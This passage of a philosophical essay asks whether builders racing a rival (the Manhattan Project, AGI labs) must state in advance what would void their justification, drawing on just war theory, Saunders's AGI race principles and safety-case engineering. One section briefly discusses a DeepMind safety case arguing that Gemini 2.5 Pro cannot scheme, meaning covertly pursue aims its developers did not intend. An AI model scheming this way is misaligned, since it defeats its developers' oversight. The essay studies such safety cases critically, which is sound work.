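Rodin believes that someone in this position does wrong either way. In another of his examples, a man dangles a person out of a window for fun, repents, and finds he is too weak to pull the person back in. Rodin holds that the man must not let go, but that he still does wrong by dangling the person. Steinhoff and Moellendorf reply that holding on is not wrong at all once it is part of a rescue. Their view seems more natural, provided the man really is trying to rescue the person. A builder that says it must continue because of the danger it created should likewise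 be able to show what it is doing to reduce that danger, such as offering the rival a joint halt.

Fabre thinks it matters who would benefit from continuing a war. When a government's wrongful war has created a new danger, she thinks the government should stop fighting if continuing would mainly protect people who were responsible for the war or can be presumed to have consented to it, because further fighting would kill innocent people. But the new danger can justify continuing if this would protect people who had no part in the original wrong. Oddly, a builder that keeps its research secret may then find it easier to justify continuing on citizens' behalf, since people who never heard of a project cannot have consented to it.

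She also considers the objection that letting wrongdoers continue will encourage others to start unjust wars and acquire a justification later. She replies in part that leaders remain liable to punishment for starting the war. She adds that acting rightly sometimes gives bad people an incentive to do wrong. For example, police may shoot a suicide bomber to save 500 bystanders even if a corrupt colleague will exploit the precedent. These are fair answers when punishment is likely, but a builder that wins its race may be in no danger of it.

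Both sides can use the same reasoning. In *Jus ex Bello and Just War as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, three West Point cadets, Anderson, Batkin and Van der Walt, imagine a war in which new allies join each side after the start and the original enemies then leave. The allies still fighting are not to blame for the war, and each may have a just cause for continuing. The cadets think this may show that the theory needs revising. Two builders could reach a similar position if each alarmed the other into working harder, since each could then truthfully say that stopping alone would increase the danger.

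Moellendorf's duty to pursue diplomatic remedies is especially important in such a case, because an agreement to stop would remove both builders' reasons. Each would have to propose one and offer to let the other check that it complies.

### Whether these theories require a prior statement

All these philosophers expect governments to keep reassessing their wars. Lazar goes furthest, writing that the question whether fighting is justified "must be asked constantly". But none of them says a government must announce in advance what finding would lead it to end the war. Lazar comes closest, saying that a legitimate authority should declare and end a war publicly and keep faith in peace negotiations. A government could do all of this without telling anyone beforehand what it would accept.

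Rodin's precaution is a calculation made before the war, not an announcement. Moellendorf ended his 2008 article by saying that the world needs legal doctrines and institutions for ending wars, but he left their design to others.

If past deaths count toward a war's limit, a government has a stronger reason to record that limit at the start than these theorists mention. Without a record, it could reach a limit of 1,000 deaths and claim that its cause was always worth 2,000. A builder that had planned for 10 units of harm could make the same kind of claim at 11. Those who count only future harm also need a record, because without the original forecast nobody can tell how far to trust the new one. Both views give a reason to fix the figures at the start, but neither requires making them public.

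Such a figure should be an upper limit, and any harm below it must still be necessary. Moellendorf describes a war that is half over and has caused only 20% of the deaths its cause could justify. If there is no reason to expect the second half to be harder, the army may not cause the remaining 80%, because most of those deaths would be unnecessary. Likewise, a builder that has done half its work safely must keep to its safer methods, even if it once said it could justify more risk.

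### Demands, declarations and tests

Governments have sometimes gone further in practice. According to the historian Livy, early Rome sent a priest to the border of a state that had wronged it, to name the grievance and demand satisfaction. If the other side did not comply within 33 days, the senate could vote for war, and a priest threw a spear into enemy territory. Livy dated the ritual to the time of the kings, centuries before he wrote, so the details are doubtful. But Cicero held in *On Duties* that no war is just unless it follows a demand for satisfaction or a formal warning and declaration.

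Before the war began, Rome used its demand to tell the other side exactly what would remove the reason for war. But Rome both chose the demand and judged the reply, so it could ask for something that no state would give up. That would make its condition as empty as the MAUD Committee's.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on the opening of hostilities turned a similar idea into modern law. States that joined it agreed not to attack one another without an explicit warning, either a declaration of war that gave reasons or an ultimatum that threatened war unless the other side met certain conditions. The convention set no minimum time between the warning and the attack. A state had to specify what would prevent the war only if it chose to issue an ultimatum.

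Britain gave Germany such an ultimatum on the morning of 3 September 1939. Germany had until eleven o'clock to promise to halt its attack on Poland and withdraw its troops. It did not reply in time, and the two countries were at war. Britain had said what would keep it out of the war, but not what would end the war later. By January 1943 the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, and a withdrawal from Poland would no longer have been enough. Similarly, a builder that announces what would keep it from starting its research has not said what would make it stop once the research is under way.

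Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, states in advance what ends a state's permission to fight without the Security Council's authorisation. A state may defend itself against an armed attack until the Council, a body outside the conflict, has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The state must also report what it does to the Council immediately. In practice, states dispute whether the Council has taken the necessary measures. In April 1982 the Council demanded that Argentina withdraw from the Falkland Islands. When Argentina stayed, Britain argued that the Council's measures had not worked and that Britain's right of self-defence continued.

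A state's compliance with the duty to report can also indicate whether it believes its own justification. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its use of force against Nicaragua, which the United States had defended as protecting neighbouring states. The court observed that failure to report may be one sign that a state was not itself convinced it was acting in self-defence. The report comes after the fighting starts, so it is not an advance statement, but it commits a government to one reason before it knows which reasons will be convenient later.

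Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, came closer still in a 1984 speech, *The Uses of Military Power*. The year before, a bomber in Beirut had killed 241 American servicemen, and many Americans had found the purpose of their mission unclear. Weinberger proposed six tests for sending troops into combat. The United States should fight only for vital interests of its own or its allies, and only if it meant to win. It should have clear objectives and know how its forces could achieve them, and it should keep reassessing whether the forces still suited the objectives. It should be reasonably sure of support from the public and Congress, and it should fight only as a last resort.

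Weinberger's fourth test makes reassessment part of the decision to begin, and he said that American troops should not be in combat if the national interest no longer required it. Because he published the tests before any particular war, nobody could accuse him of fitting them to one. But they were too general to settle much, because he did not say how to recognise a vital interest, and a president who wanted to stay in a war could usually claim one. George Shultz, the secretary of state, had the opposite worry, that the tests would keep the country from using force when it should.

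An advance statement for builders could combine the best features of these practices. Like the Roman demand, it would specify what the rival could do to remove the reason for the work. Like Article 51, it would give someone else a part in deciding whether that condition had been met. Like Weinberger's tests, it would continue to apply after the start. None of the four practices does all three, so a builder cannot simply borrow one.

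### What a builder cannot withdraw

Research is also easier to hide than fighting, which limits the comparison with war. A country under attack usually knows it, but a rival may not know that the builder exists. Both armies can see whether the fighting has stopped, while neither builder can easily tell whether the other has closed a laboratory. A ceasefire between builders therefore needs inspectors much more than one between armies does.

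The most important difference is that a design, unlike an army, cannot be withdrawn. Withdrawing troops does not bring back the dead, but it prevents further killing by those troops. Forge stressed that designs last, and this changes how the continuation test works over time.

As a project nears completion, less of the harm from doing the research remains, so the threshold for finishing it falls. With half a unit of that harm left, the threshold is below 1%. If the builder counts only the remaining research harm, the test will be easiest to pass just before the design exists, when stopping would do the most good. To avoid this, the builder has to count the finished design's long-run harm as future harm until the design is finished. Suppose that this harm is 20 units, and that the rival will not produce the design if the builder stops. With half a unit of research harm left, finishing would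 add 20.5 units of harm, so the rival's chance would have to exceed about 33%, rather than 1%, to justify finishing.

That supposition is too strict, since a rival that succeeded would create the design anyway. If finishing adds the 20 units only when the rival would have failed, the threshold is about 25%, still far above 1%.

Once the design exists, that harm is in the past too, and the builder faces new decisions about making, deploying and using the weapon. Each needs its own continuation test. A government that reassesses a war every month can act on what it learns in any month, but a builder on the same schedule may finish the design between two reviews. The builder should therefore hold a review before each step that it cannot reverse.

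Moellendorf's duty to limit harm while ending a war does apply to ending research. A builder that stops still has dangerous materials to guard, records to secure and specialists whom another state might hire. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work. If the rival is still dangerous, the builder should also continue the parts of the work that protect people without adding much danger. For example, a laboratory that stops making a virus more contagious might go on developing the vaccine.

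## Whether the builder owes others a statement

William Saunders comes very close to asking people who build dangerous technology to say in advance what would make them stop. Theorists of war do not ask governments for a similar statement about when they would stop fighting. Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on teams preparing to control AI systems smarter than most people. He resigned because he was uncomfortable with its leaders' decisions. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) proposes eight principles for people doing such work, which he arrived at by imagining himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He liked to think he would have resigned as Rotblat did, but admitted that he didn't know.

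Saunders defines racing by the reason a person gives for acting. Suppose Alice does something that harms other people. She is racing if she defends it by saying that it makes her more likely to beat Bob, and that her winning instead of Bob does the world enough good to outweigh the harm. This is a rival-threat justification. Alice is racing even if she thinks her work has no effect on how hard Bob tries.

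Saunders's third principle is that a racer should have an exit strategy. She should write down the conditions under which she would stop, and plan how to stop. He says the conditions should include a lead so large that she no longer needs to hurry, and a change in either side that makes her victory less of an improvement over her rival's. He thinks an AI company could not realistically send everyone home, and that doing so would not help. It could instead stop trying to make its models more capable, and work on products and on making models of fixed ability more reliable.

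Saunders does not say who should see the written conditions, so a builder could follow his principle by writing them down and showing no one. A stronger requirement would be to give them to an overseer who also sees the intelligence about the rival, and a still stronger one would be to publish them. If the conditions are met, the builder might be bound to stop, or there might only be a presumption that it should stop, so that it would have to justify continuing. These demands differ enough that an argument for one may not support another.

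### What the people at risk can ask for

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son, and the man's wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that the company wronged the residents even though it injured none of the protesters, because it could expose them to danger at will and with impunity. Impunity here includes not having to justify oneself to the people one endangers, or to anyone else. The argument draws on republican political philosophers, who hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind.

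A builder that endangers a town without telling anyone what would make it stop has similar power, even if it intends to stop at the right time. If it publishes a condition for stopping, residents can notice when the condition is met and demand an explanation. But they still have no say in the condition, and perhaps no remedy if the builder ignores it. Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that people are free of domination only if they have some control over the power that endangers them. By that standard, a public statement is only part of what the builder owes.

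Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who hold power must normally follow clear rules that the people subject to it know in advance. He defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. Lazar was writing about governments and companies that use secret or unintelligible computer systems, for instance to decide who gets bail or credit, but his definition also covers a laboratory whose accident could kill its neighbours. He thinks a state that acted for good ends, but so secretly that its citizens could not possibly tell whether it exercised power properly, would not be legitimate, partly because they could not hold it to account.

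*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private power also needs legitimacy, though the right way to get it depends on the kind of power and how burdensome the procedure is. A private laboratory might therefore have to publish the conditions that would void its justification without having to win a vote.

Many theorists of public justification would deny that having a good reason obliges anyone to present it. They hold that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that people can have such a reason even if nobody has told them about it. By analogy, if the rival is dangerous enough, the townspeople may have sufficient reason to accept the laboratory even if they never hear that reason.

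Jürgen Habermas disagrees, because he thinks that only a real discussion can justify a norm. Gerald Gaus does not require a discussion, but he counts a reason as openly justified only if it would withstand strong criticism from others and new information. His standard does not oblige a builder to publish anything, but a builder that has never shown its reason to critics cannot be confident that the reason would survive their criticism. The builder also has to consider what new information would defeat its reason, which is most of the work of writing an advance statement.

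A more practical difficulty is that nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If being put at risk entitles people to a statement, every driver seems to owe one to every pedestrian. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* argues that this difficulty seems fatal to any right against being put at risk, unless somebody can adequately explain how much risk violates it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept such a right but run into notorious puzzles when they try to define it. These puzzles are little help to a builder that justifies its work by pointing to a rival, because it has conceded that the work would be too dangerous without one. By its own account, the risk is above the threshold, wherever that lies.

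A builder who offers money instead of reasons cannot compensate the dead, and may not be there to pay after a catastrophe. Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to play an immensely important role in reconciling people to risky but highly beneficial activities, but that may only suit cases like an ordinary factory.

The philosopher Aaron James, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, suggests giving people a suitable opportunity to control their own exposure. People who know about a leaky laboratory can move away from it, but moving won't protect them from a pandemic or a nuclear war. They can control such dangers only through politics, and they can't use politics to control a project if they don't know what it is for or when it is supposed to end.

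### How much to publish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) shows that a secret plan need not be unjust with the example of a raid on the local mafia, which would fail if the state announced the date. The state can still publish the rule that police may make surprise raids. A builder could likewise publish its reason for the work and the kind of finding that would end it, and give the details, such as which factories its agents are watching, only to an overseer. It could release the details later, as governments do when they declassify documents. The danger is that the builder will settle for a rule so general that it excludes nothing, such as "We will stop when it is safe to do so," which is easy to publish because nobody could hold the builder to it.

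Immanuel Kant thought that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. For example, a large state might want to absorb a small neighbour to keep its own territory continuous. If it announced this policy, the small states would unite against it. The philosopher David Luban suggests that failing this test is a sign of injustice only if the opposition that publicity would provoke is at least partly justified.

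Luban's suggestion helps in judging a builder's reasons for secrecy. Keeping the condition secret is probably evidence against the work if the reason is that the builder's own scientists would leave once they knew the real purpose, but not if the reason is that the rival would pretend to meet the condition. Groves could hardly have put his remark about the Soviets in a recruiting notice, because scientists like Rotblat might have stayed away.

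In an emergency, even a general statement may reveal too much. Lazar accepts that a task's moral importance can sometimes override objections about legitimacy. The British in 1941 had a good claim to such an exception, since announcing the work might have spurred Germany on. But Lazar also thinks there is always some reason to satisfy the demands of legitimacy, and a builder that can't tell the public anything can nearly always tell someone outside the project. Saunders adds that the fear of informing enemies should not always be decisive, and that a builder who appeals to it should describe a specific threat based on active intelligence.

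### Colleagues who joined for the stated reason

In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that infected people had used them. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would not have gone to her shift if she had known. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss these cases because of the danger to the cleaners, but the cleaners also had a complaint about the terms on which they had agreed to work. Scientists who join a project because of a rival have the same complaint if their leaders learn that the rival has given up and don't tell them. The scientists are also helping to endanger other people for a reason that no longer exists.

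One might reply that leaders have a duty to respond to reasons when they arise, but no duty to predict them. A doctor must take a patient off a drug that is harming him, whether or not she listed that side effect beforehand. Similarly, Groves could have passed on the news about Germany when it came, and everyone at Los Alamos could then have decided whether to stay.

This reply is right that people can act well without a list. But doctors still tell patients which symptoms should make them stop taking a drug, because patients notice things that doctors don't see. The British scientists who seem to have ruled out a German bomb in 1943 would have had a clear reason to tell the Americans if they had known that this finding was supposed to end the project. Staff who have never been told what news would be decisive also can't tell when their leaders are withholding it.

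Recruits have another reason to want the statement early: they must decide whether to join before the evidence arrives. If a recruit had asked what would end the project, Groves could have answered by being candid about his existing aims, without having to foresee anything about Germany. The point about responding to reasons therefore does not excuse leaders who keep quiet about what they already want.

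Supporters outside the project are in much the same position. If a builder needs their help, they can ask for conditions before they give it, but they usually have no leverage afterwards. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. According to Saunders, they had some influence then over whether the government made the bomb a priority, but none later over how the government used it. Einstein afterwards said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

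These arguments support a statement that staff and sponsors can read, but it need not be public. A presumption would be enough for most of the arguments, because employees who know the condition has come true can judge the builder's excuse for themselves and leave if they find it poor. But they must also be free to say why. Saunders reports that OpenAI threatened departing employees, including him, with the loss of equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It took steps to undo these agreements only after they became public. Under such terms, employees who thought the company had broken its own conditions could have left, but could not safely have warned anyone else.

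### The builder as judge of its own excuses

Saunders doubts that people who have put a lot of time and energy into building something, even into making it safe, can think critically about its dangers. Companies also have a financial interest. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing to artificial general intelligence, points out that industries from tobacco to oil have defended their profits with creative arguments against regulation, though it leaves open whether the argument for racing is another of these. The hiring experiments described earlier showed that people can shift their standards to reach a conclusion they favour.

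If builders are poor judges of their own excuses, a private record of what would void the justification is a sensible precaution, but nobody else can rely on it. People who depend on the builder's judgement, including the government that pays for the work and the public at risk, can reasonably ask the builder to deposit that record in confidence with somebody who has no stake in the work. That person must also be able to see and understand the evidence about the rival. Saunders urges engineers to consider working in government or for independent bodies, because if the companies employ all the talent, nobody outside them will be able to assess their claims.

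When readers discussed *Principles for the AGI Race* on the forum LessWrong, some doubted that a wider audience is always better. One quoted Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site. Habryka thinks that organisations that try to be accountable to "the public" end up hiding behind a press office, because somebody always misunderstands them and they respond by saying less. He prefers that a small group the organisation trusts, such as auditors or a board, examine its actions closely and in a way outsiders can see. Saunders conceded that his call for the broadest possible authority was under-defined, but he still wanted builders to try to widen the group they answer to. A deposit with an overseer whose name and powers are public would partly satisfy both Habryka and Saunders.

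An overseer also helps with the objection that unforeseen events can make a fixed condition foolish, as the promise about heavy water would have been. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied a similar problem in contracts. They argued that because firms cannot practically write down what should happen in every possible event, it matters a great deal who may decide in the events they left out. They identified ownership with the right to make those decisions. If a contract between a mine and a power station does not mention opening a second shaft, the owner of the mine decides whether to open one. A builder that states some conditions but reserves every unforeseen case for its own judgement has kept the same right, and may have given up little.

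Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied this approach to investment in 1992. In one arrangement they studied, an entrepreneur controls the firm while it does well, and control passes to the investor if it does badly. The entrepreneur and investor do not have to foresee what the firm should do in a crisis, because they agree only on when control passes. A builder's condition could work the same way. If inspectors reported that the rival's laboratory had closed, the builder would need the overseer's approval to continue. The overseer might approve if the laboratory had merely moved to another city.

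How much discretion to allow depends on how easily the builder can mislead the overseer. In the worked example, the rival causes 40 units of expected harm if nobody impedes it and 15 if the builder does, while the builder's work adds 10. If the builder's condition comes true before the work has caused any harm, there is an 80% chance that the rival has really given up and a 20% chance that it is as dangerous as before.

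If the condition is binding, the builder stops and the expected harm is 8 units, a fifth of 40. An overseer who could always tell whether the rival was still dangerous would let the work continue only if it was, and the expected harm would be 5 units, a fifth of the 25 that remain when the work goes ahead. But each time the overseer lets the work continue after the rival has given up, the work does 10 units of harm without any benefit. If the overseer makes this mistake in more than 37.5% of the cases where the rival has given up, the binding condition is better. Discretion therefore makes sense if the overseer is reasonably independent, but not if it is a committee that approves most of what the builder proposes.

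Some builders will refuse to state any condition. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to disclose what it knows. They had in mind rules like the one from an English case of 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The miller could not recover his lost profits because he had not told the carrier that the mill depended on the delivery. A similar rule would treat the purpose a builder gave when asking for money or recruits as its only purpose, and require the work to stop when that purpose lapsed. Builders with other purposes would then have a strong reason to declare them.

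### What to tell the rival

A rival that builds partly out of fear of the builder might be glad to know what would lead the builder to stop, since it could make itself safer by meeting those conditions. Saunders thinks builders should at least try negotiation, which takes few resources compared with racing and cannot succeed unless someone tries it. A builder that has never told the rival what it wants has made little effort to negotiate.

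It is less clear that the builder owes the rival such a statement. A rival government that is also racing, and has stated no conditions of its own, has little basis for complaint. But its people may have had no say in its project, and the builder's work endangers them too, so they have a claim. The builder's own citizens also have one, because they remain in danger if the two governments miss a chance to halt together. The duty to tell the rival is therefore mostly a duty to the people of both countries.

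Telling the rival the condition can also show it what to fake. In the worked example, expected harm is 25 units while both sides continue. If telling the rival leads it to stop, the builder stops too and, on the simplest assumption, neither does further harm, which saves 25 units. If the rival only pretends to stop and the builder believes it, the rival continues unimpeded and expected harm rises by 15 units, to 40. Telling the rival is therefore worth the risk if a real halt is more than 60% as likely as a successful deception. For example, a 10% chance of a real halt would outweigh a 15% chance of deception. Good inspectors strengthen the case for telling the rival because they make deception less likely to work.

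Some conditions are also much easier to fake than others. A rival that dismantles a reactor in front of inspectors has given up something it cannot quickly replace. But a comfortable lead, one of the conditions Saunders suggests, is dangerous to publish. A rival that knew the builder would slow down at a lead of two years could hide its progress and wait. A builder should tell the rival about conditions that are hard to fake, and share the others only with the overseer.

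A rival also has to believe the builder. If the builder can continue whenever it persuades its own overseer, the rival has little reason to dismantle anything. A binding condition therefore reassures the rival much more than a presumption does, although it handles unforeseen events worse. The builder might bind itself to the few conditions it negotiates with the rival, with inspectors to confirm them, and treat the rest as presumptions.

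### When a new reason may replace an old one

A builder may have another good reason for the work by the time the condition it said would void its justification comes true. It would be perverse to make the builder abandon justified work merely because its first reason has gone. In 1945 the hope of ending the war with Japan was at least a serious reason to continue work on the atomic bomb, and nobody could fairly dismiss it just because most of the scientists had joined for a different reason.

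If a builder continues the work for a new reason, that reason must be strong enough, alone or with whatever remains of the old ones, to justify the harm still to come. The builder should also admit that the old reason has gone. Otherwise people will go on supporting the work for a purpose it no longer serves. The builder then needs fresh agreement from the people who agreed to the old purpose. Lazar thinks that legitimate power extends only as far as its justified objectives require, and that people have the right to exercise it only because others have authorised them. On that view, an overseer who approved a bomb to deter Germany had not approved one to drop on Japan. The new reason also needs its own conditions for stopping, since otherwise the builder would escape the duty to state such conditions by changing its reason.

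The Manhattan Project did not come close to meeting these requirements. In July 1945 Szilárd and other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The justification based on Japan may still have been sound, but the project's leaders did not want to hear from those who had joined for another reason.

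When the reason for dangerous work no longer holds, the builder should normally pause until the overseer agrees to a new one, because the objection to the work applies again as soon as the old reason fails. If a pause would itself lead to deaths, as it might have in the Pacific war, the overseer can let the work continue for a few weeks while it decides.

A builder that keeps replacing its justification deserves suspicion, even when each new reason is respectable. If the rival it cites changes from Germany to Japan and then to the Soviet Union, and the work never stops, it looks as though the builder would have continued without any of them. The builder can avoid some of this suspicion by listing at the start its reasons that don't depend on a rival. British officials who favoured keeping the bomb after Germany's defeat had a reason that the MAUD Committee had already given in 1941. But nobody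 had shown the committee's remark to the scientists recruited to stop Hitler, so they had cause to feel misled.

### Whether a statement makes bad work respectable

People who think the work should never begin may regard all of this as harmful. Forge, who wants to ban weapons research altogether, could say that careful rules for stopping make starting look responsible. One reader in the LessWrong discussion praised Saunders for telling people who do something risky or dubious what else they should at least do. An opponent would worry that an official with a signed list of conditions may feel he has dealt with the ethics of the project.

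According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's publicity test can show that an action is wrong but never that it is right. Similarly, failing to say in advance what would void the justification should count against the builder, but a good statement should not count as a reason to begin the research.

The decision to begin needs its own standard, because a builder who fails to meet it could still write excellent conditions for stopping. Saunders at first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, to allow for mistakes in estimating them. The worked example, with a benefit of 25 units and a harm of 10, would fall far short of that. After a reader objected that the tenfold requirement would cripple most responsible builders, he instead suggested requiring something like 95% confidence that the work does more good than harm, allowing for bias.

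The objection still has some force, because people do mistake completing paperwork for acting rightly. But a builder that has to state its conditions may find that it has no usable ones, as the MAUD Committee would have. Anyone who read the committee's exception for complete disarmament before deciding whether to help would have learned that the bomb had a purpose beyond beating Hitler, and for some that would have been a reason to refuse.

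### Organisations, leaders and staff

The organisation should make the public statement or the confidential deposit, because it imposes the risk and controls the evidence. For AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who held developers of general-purpose systems primarily responsible for addressing most risks, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper concluded that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because competition discourages precaution. If that is right, a government should require the statement and appoint the overseer rather than wait for builders to volunteer.

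Leaders have their own duty, because their aims may differ from those the organisation has announced. A leader who signs the statement should be vouching that she knows of no other purpose that would keep the work going. If Groves had signed one that mentioned only Germany, his remark at dinner would have shown that he had deceived his staff.

Ordinary employees usually cannot publish secrets or stop the work, so it would be unfair to demand a public statement from them. It is fair to ask them to keep a private record, which takes almost no effort and might have prompted Feynman to ask the question he never asked. Saunders thinks employees should notice when their leaders withhold information from them or fail to consider alternatives seriously. He considers leaving the safest default in those cases, though in the later discussion he accepted that someone might reasonably stay if leaving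 would achieve nothing. Such a person could still decide how promising a campaign for a pause would have to look before quitting to support it.

Employees might also tell one another their conditions for leaving. If Rotblat had told a few friends early in 1944 that he would go home if Germany gave up its bomb, they could have guessed why he left in December, even though the head of security had forbidden him to give the reason. A security officer would call that a leak, and in wartime he might be right. But the friends would have learned only that the danger they had come to prevent had probably passed, which their leaders should already have told them.

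## What an adequate statement contains

"We will stop when Germany is no longer a threat" was too vague to have helped Rotblat. Repairing it shows what an adequate statement needs, because each missing part gives the builder a different way to continue the work.

An adequate statement says which premise the justification depends on. For the Manhattan Project, that premise was that Germany might build an atomic bomb. When the German army launched a large offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, the project's leaders had just learned that Germany had no bomb, but they could still truthfully have called it a threat.

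"We will stop when Germany cannot build a bomb" states the premise but not which observations would disprove it. Nobody can observe an inability, but agents can look for the things a bomb requires, such as a plant for separating uranium. If the builder has not listed these things, it can always name another that its agents have yet to check. The list should also include facts that would discredit the builder's sources, since the premise may rest on one false informant.

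An adequate statement gives the level of confidence required to stop, because two officials can agree on every observation and still disagree about whether to stop. Suppose both put the chance that the rival threat is real at 10%. One thinks that is low enough to stop, while the other wants to continue as long as there is any chance at all. Without a stated level, no realistic evidence will oblige the second official to agree to stop.

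The statement should also set a date on which someone must recalculate the chance that the rival has a plant if the search has found nothing. Suppose a builder thinks this chance is 40%, and that the builder's agents would have a 10% chance of finding an existing plant in any month. After one month without a discovery, the chance that there is a plant falls only to 37.5%, but after a year it is about 16%, and after two years about 5%. Without a set date, people who read a report of "nothing new" every month may never notice the decline. The builder must also keep searching until that date.

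The statement must name the people who will decide whether a condition has been met, or the decision will fall to whoever runs the project. These people need technical knowledge as well as independence. A panel of eminent outsiders who could not tell a reactor from a uranium plant would have to rely on the project's staff to interpret the evidence.

An adequate statement says what the builder will do if one of its conditions comes true. Otherwise the builder can hold a review and carry on. The right response may be something other than a halt. If the rival turns out to be years further behind than the builder feared, slowing down and taking more care may be enough. If the rival would ignore a deterrent, the builder might switch to working on defences. The people judging whether a condition has come true may also be reluctant to say it has if the only consequence is a complete halt.

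Finally, the statement must be open to amendment, since a promise about heavy water would have become foolish once the MAUD Committee changed its mind about what a bomb required. But a builder that can amend its conditions freely can escape them, so it should keep the old text, date and explain each change, and get the judges' approval. It should not be able to ask the judges to loosen a condition while they are deciding whether that condition has been met.

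### How safety engineers record doubts

Engineers who build dangerous machinery already write down what would defeat their claims. The makers of an aircraft system or a medical device may have to produce an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. In one approach, called eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them, so a successful test adds no confidence until someone says which doubt it removes.

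*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, considers the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The claim would be false if experts found an ambiguity or if users misread the keys. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors, but this evidence leaves six doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may not have been typical.

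The review followed accepted practice, which closes the doubt about its quality. Goodenough and colleagues also treat the doubts about the old design, the logs' accuracy and the number of trials as closed. A maker might close them by comparing version numbers, auditing the logs and running more trials. The doubts about untypical users and conditions stay open. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6 (read "four out of six") and warn that this is not a fraction, so it does not mean the markings have a 67% chance of being clear. The two open doubts are more informative than the score because they show what work remains.

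Engineers call a reason to doubt the evidence, such as inaccurate logs, an undermining defeater. A reason to doubt what the evidence shows, such as atypical users, is an undercutting defeater. Both leave open whether the claim is true, so a builder can treat both as undercutting.

An intelligence officer whose agents have found no bomb plant has much the same doubts as the makers of the keypad. The agents may have invented their reports, been too few, or searched the wrong region. The officer can work out a next step from each doubt.

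*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, or "defeater". The form has spaces for the claim affected, why the doubt matters, who raised it, what would trigger it, its date and status, the plan for monitoring it, and the remaining risk. One card records that the sensors in a drone's collision-avoidance system can disagree in glare. It lists the doubt as open and notes that the remedy is not available on every airframe. A builder could adopt most of this form, but it has no space for a promise to stop. Engineers usually respond to a defeater by improving the machine or the argument, but neither would restore a builder's justification once the rival has given up.

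Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case does not define "severe harm", and recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case stays valid. It also argues that the case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the developer is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. A builder's statement also needs to define its terms, give an expiry date and list the observations that would invalidate it.

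A builder must also say whether its required confidence applies to each claim or to the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment has only seven components, but 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each. If a builder is 90% confident in each of the five claims of a rival-threat justification, and the claims are independent, it should be only 59% confident that all five are true. The paper also recommends appointing outside challengers to look for flaws.

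Judges could be required to show that they understand what they are judging. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers sign a statement that they understand enough to decide, support it with evidence that they can explain and challenge the argument, and list what they do not understand. The paper also proposes tests of this understanding, but they have not yet been tried on anyone.

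### Exact and general conditions

Suppose that in 1942 the Allies had promised to stop work on the bomb if Germany had less than five tonnes of heavy water by June 1944. Anyone with a reliable count could have checked this condition, but officials who wanted to continue could have inflated the count, and Germany could have hidden its stock. The condition might also have been a poor measure of the threat, because Germany could have met it and still built a bomb without heavy water.

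A promise to stop if Germany was "not seriously pursuing a bomb" covers every way of making one, but it is vague. A builder that wants to continue can count a single laboratory or an old report of uranium purchases as serious pursuit. Gohar and colleagues found the same weakness in engineering, where several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people record minor doubts in detail and leave out the serious ones. A builder could do this by writing exact conditions about heavy water and none about its own plans for the bomb.

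It is better to combine a general condition with exact ones. The general condition gives the purpose, and the exact ones describe evidence that will normally be enough to show that the general condition has been met. If an exact condition is met, the builder can still ask the judges to let the work continue, but has to explain why the general condition is unmet. If no exact condition is met but the threat has plainly gone, the judges can use the general condition to stop the work. This leaves room for unforeseen evidence without letting the builder alone decide what counts.

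### A statement for September 1942

The draft below is invented, including its figures. It shows what the leaders of the American project could have written in September 1942, when Groves took charge.

1. We are building this weapon because Germany may build one before the war ends. We also think that using it might decide the war. If either reason fails, the other must justify the work alone.
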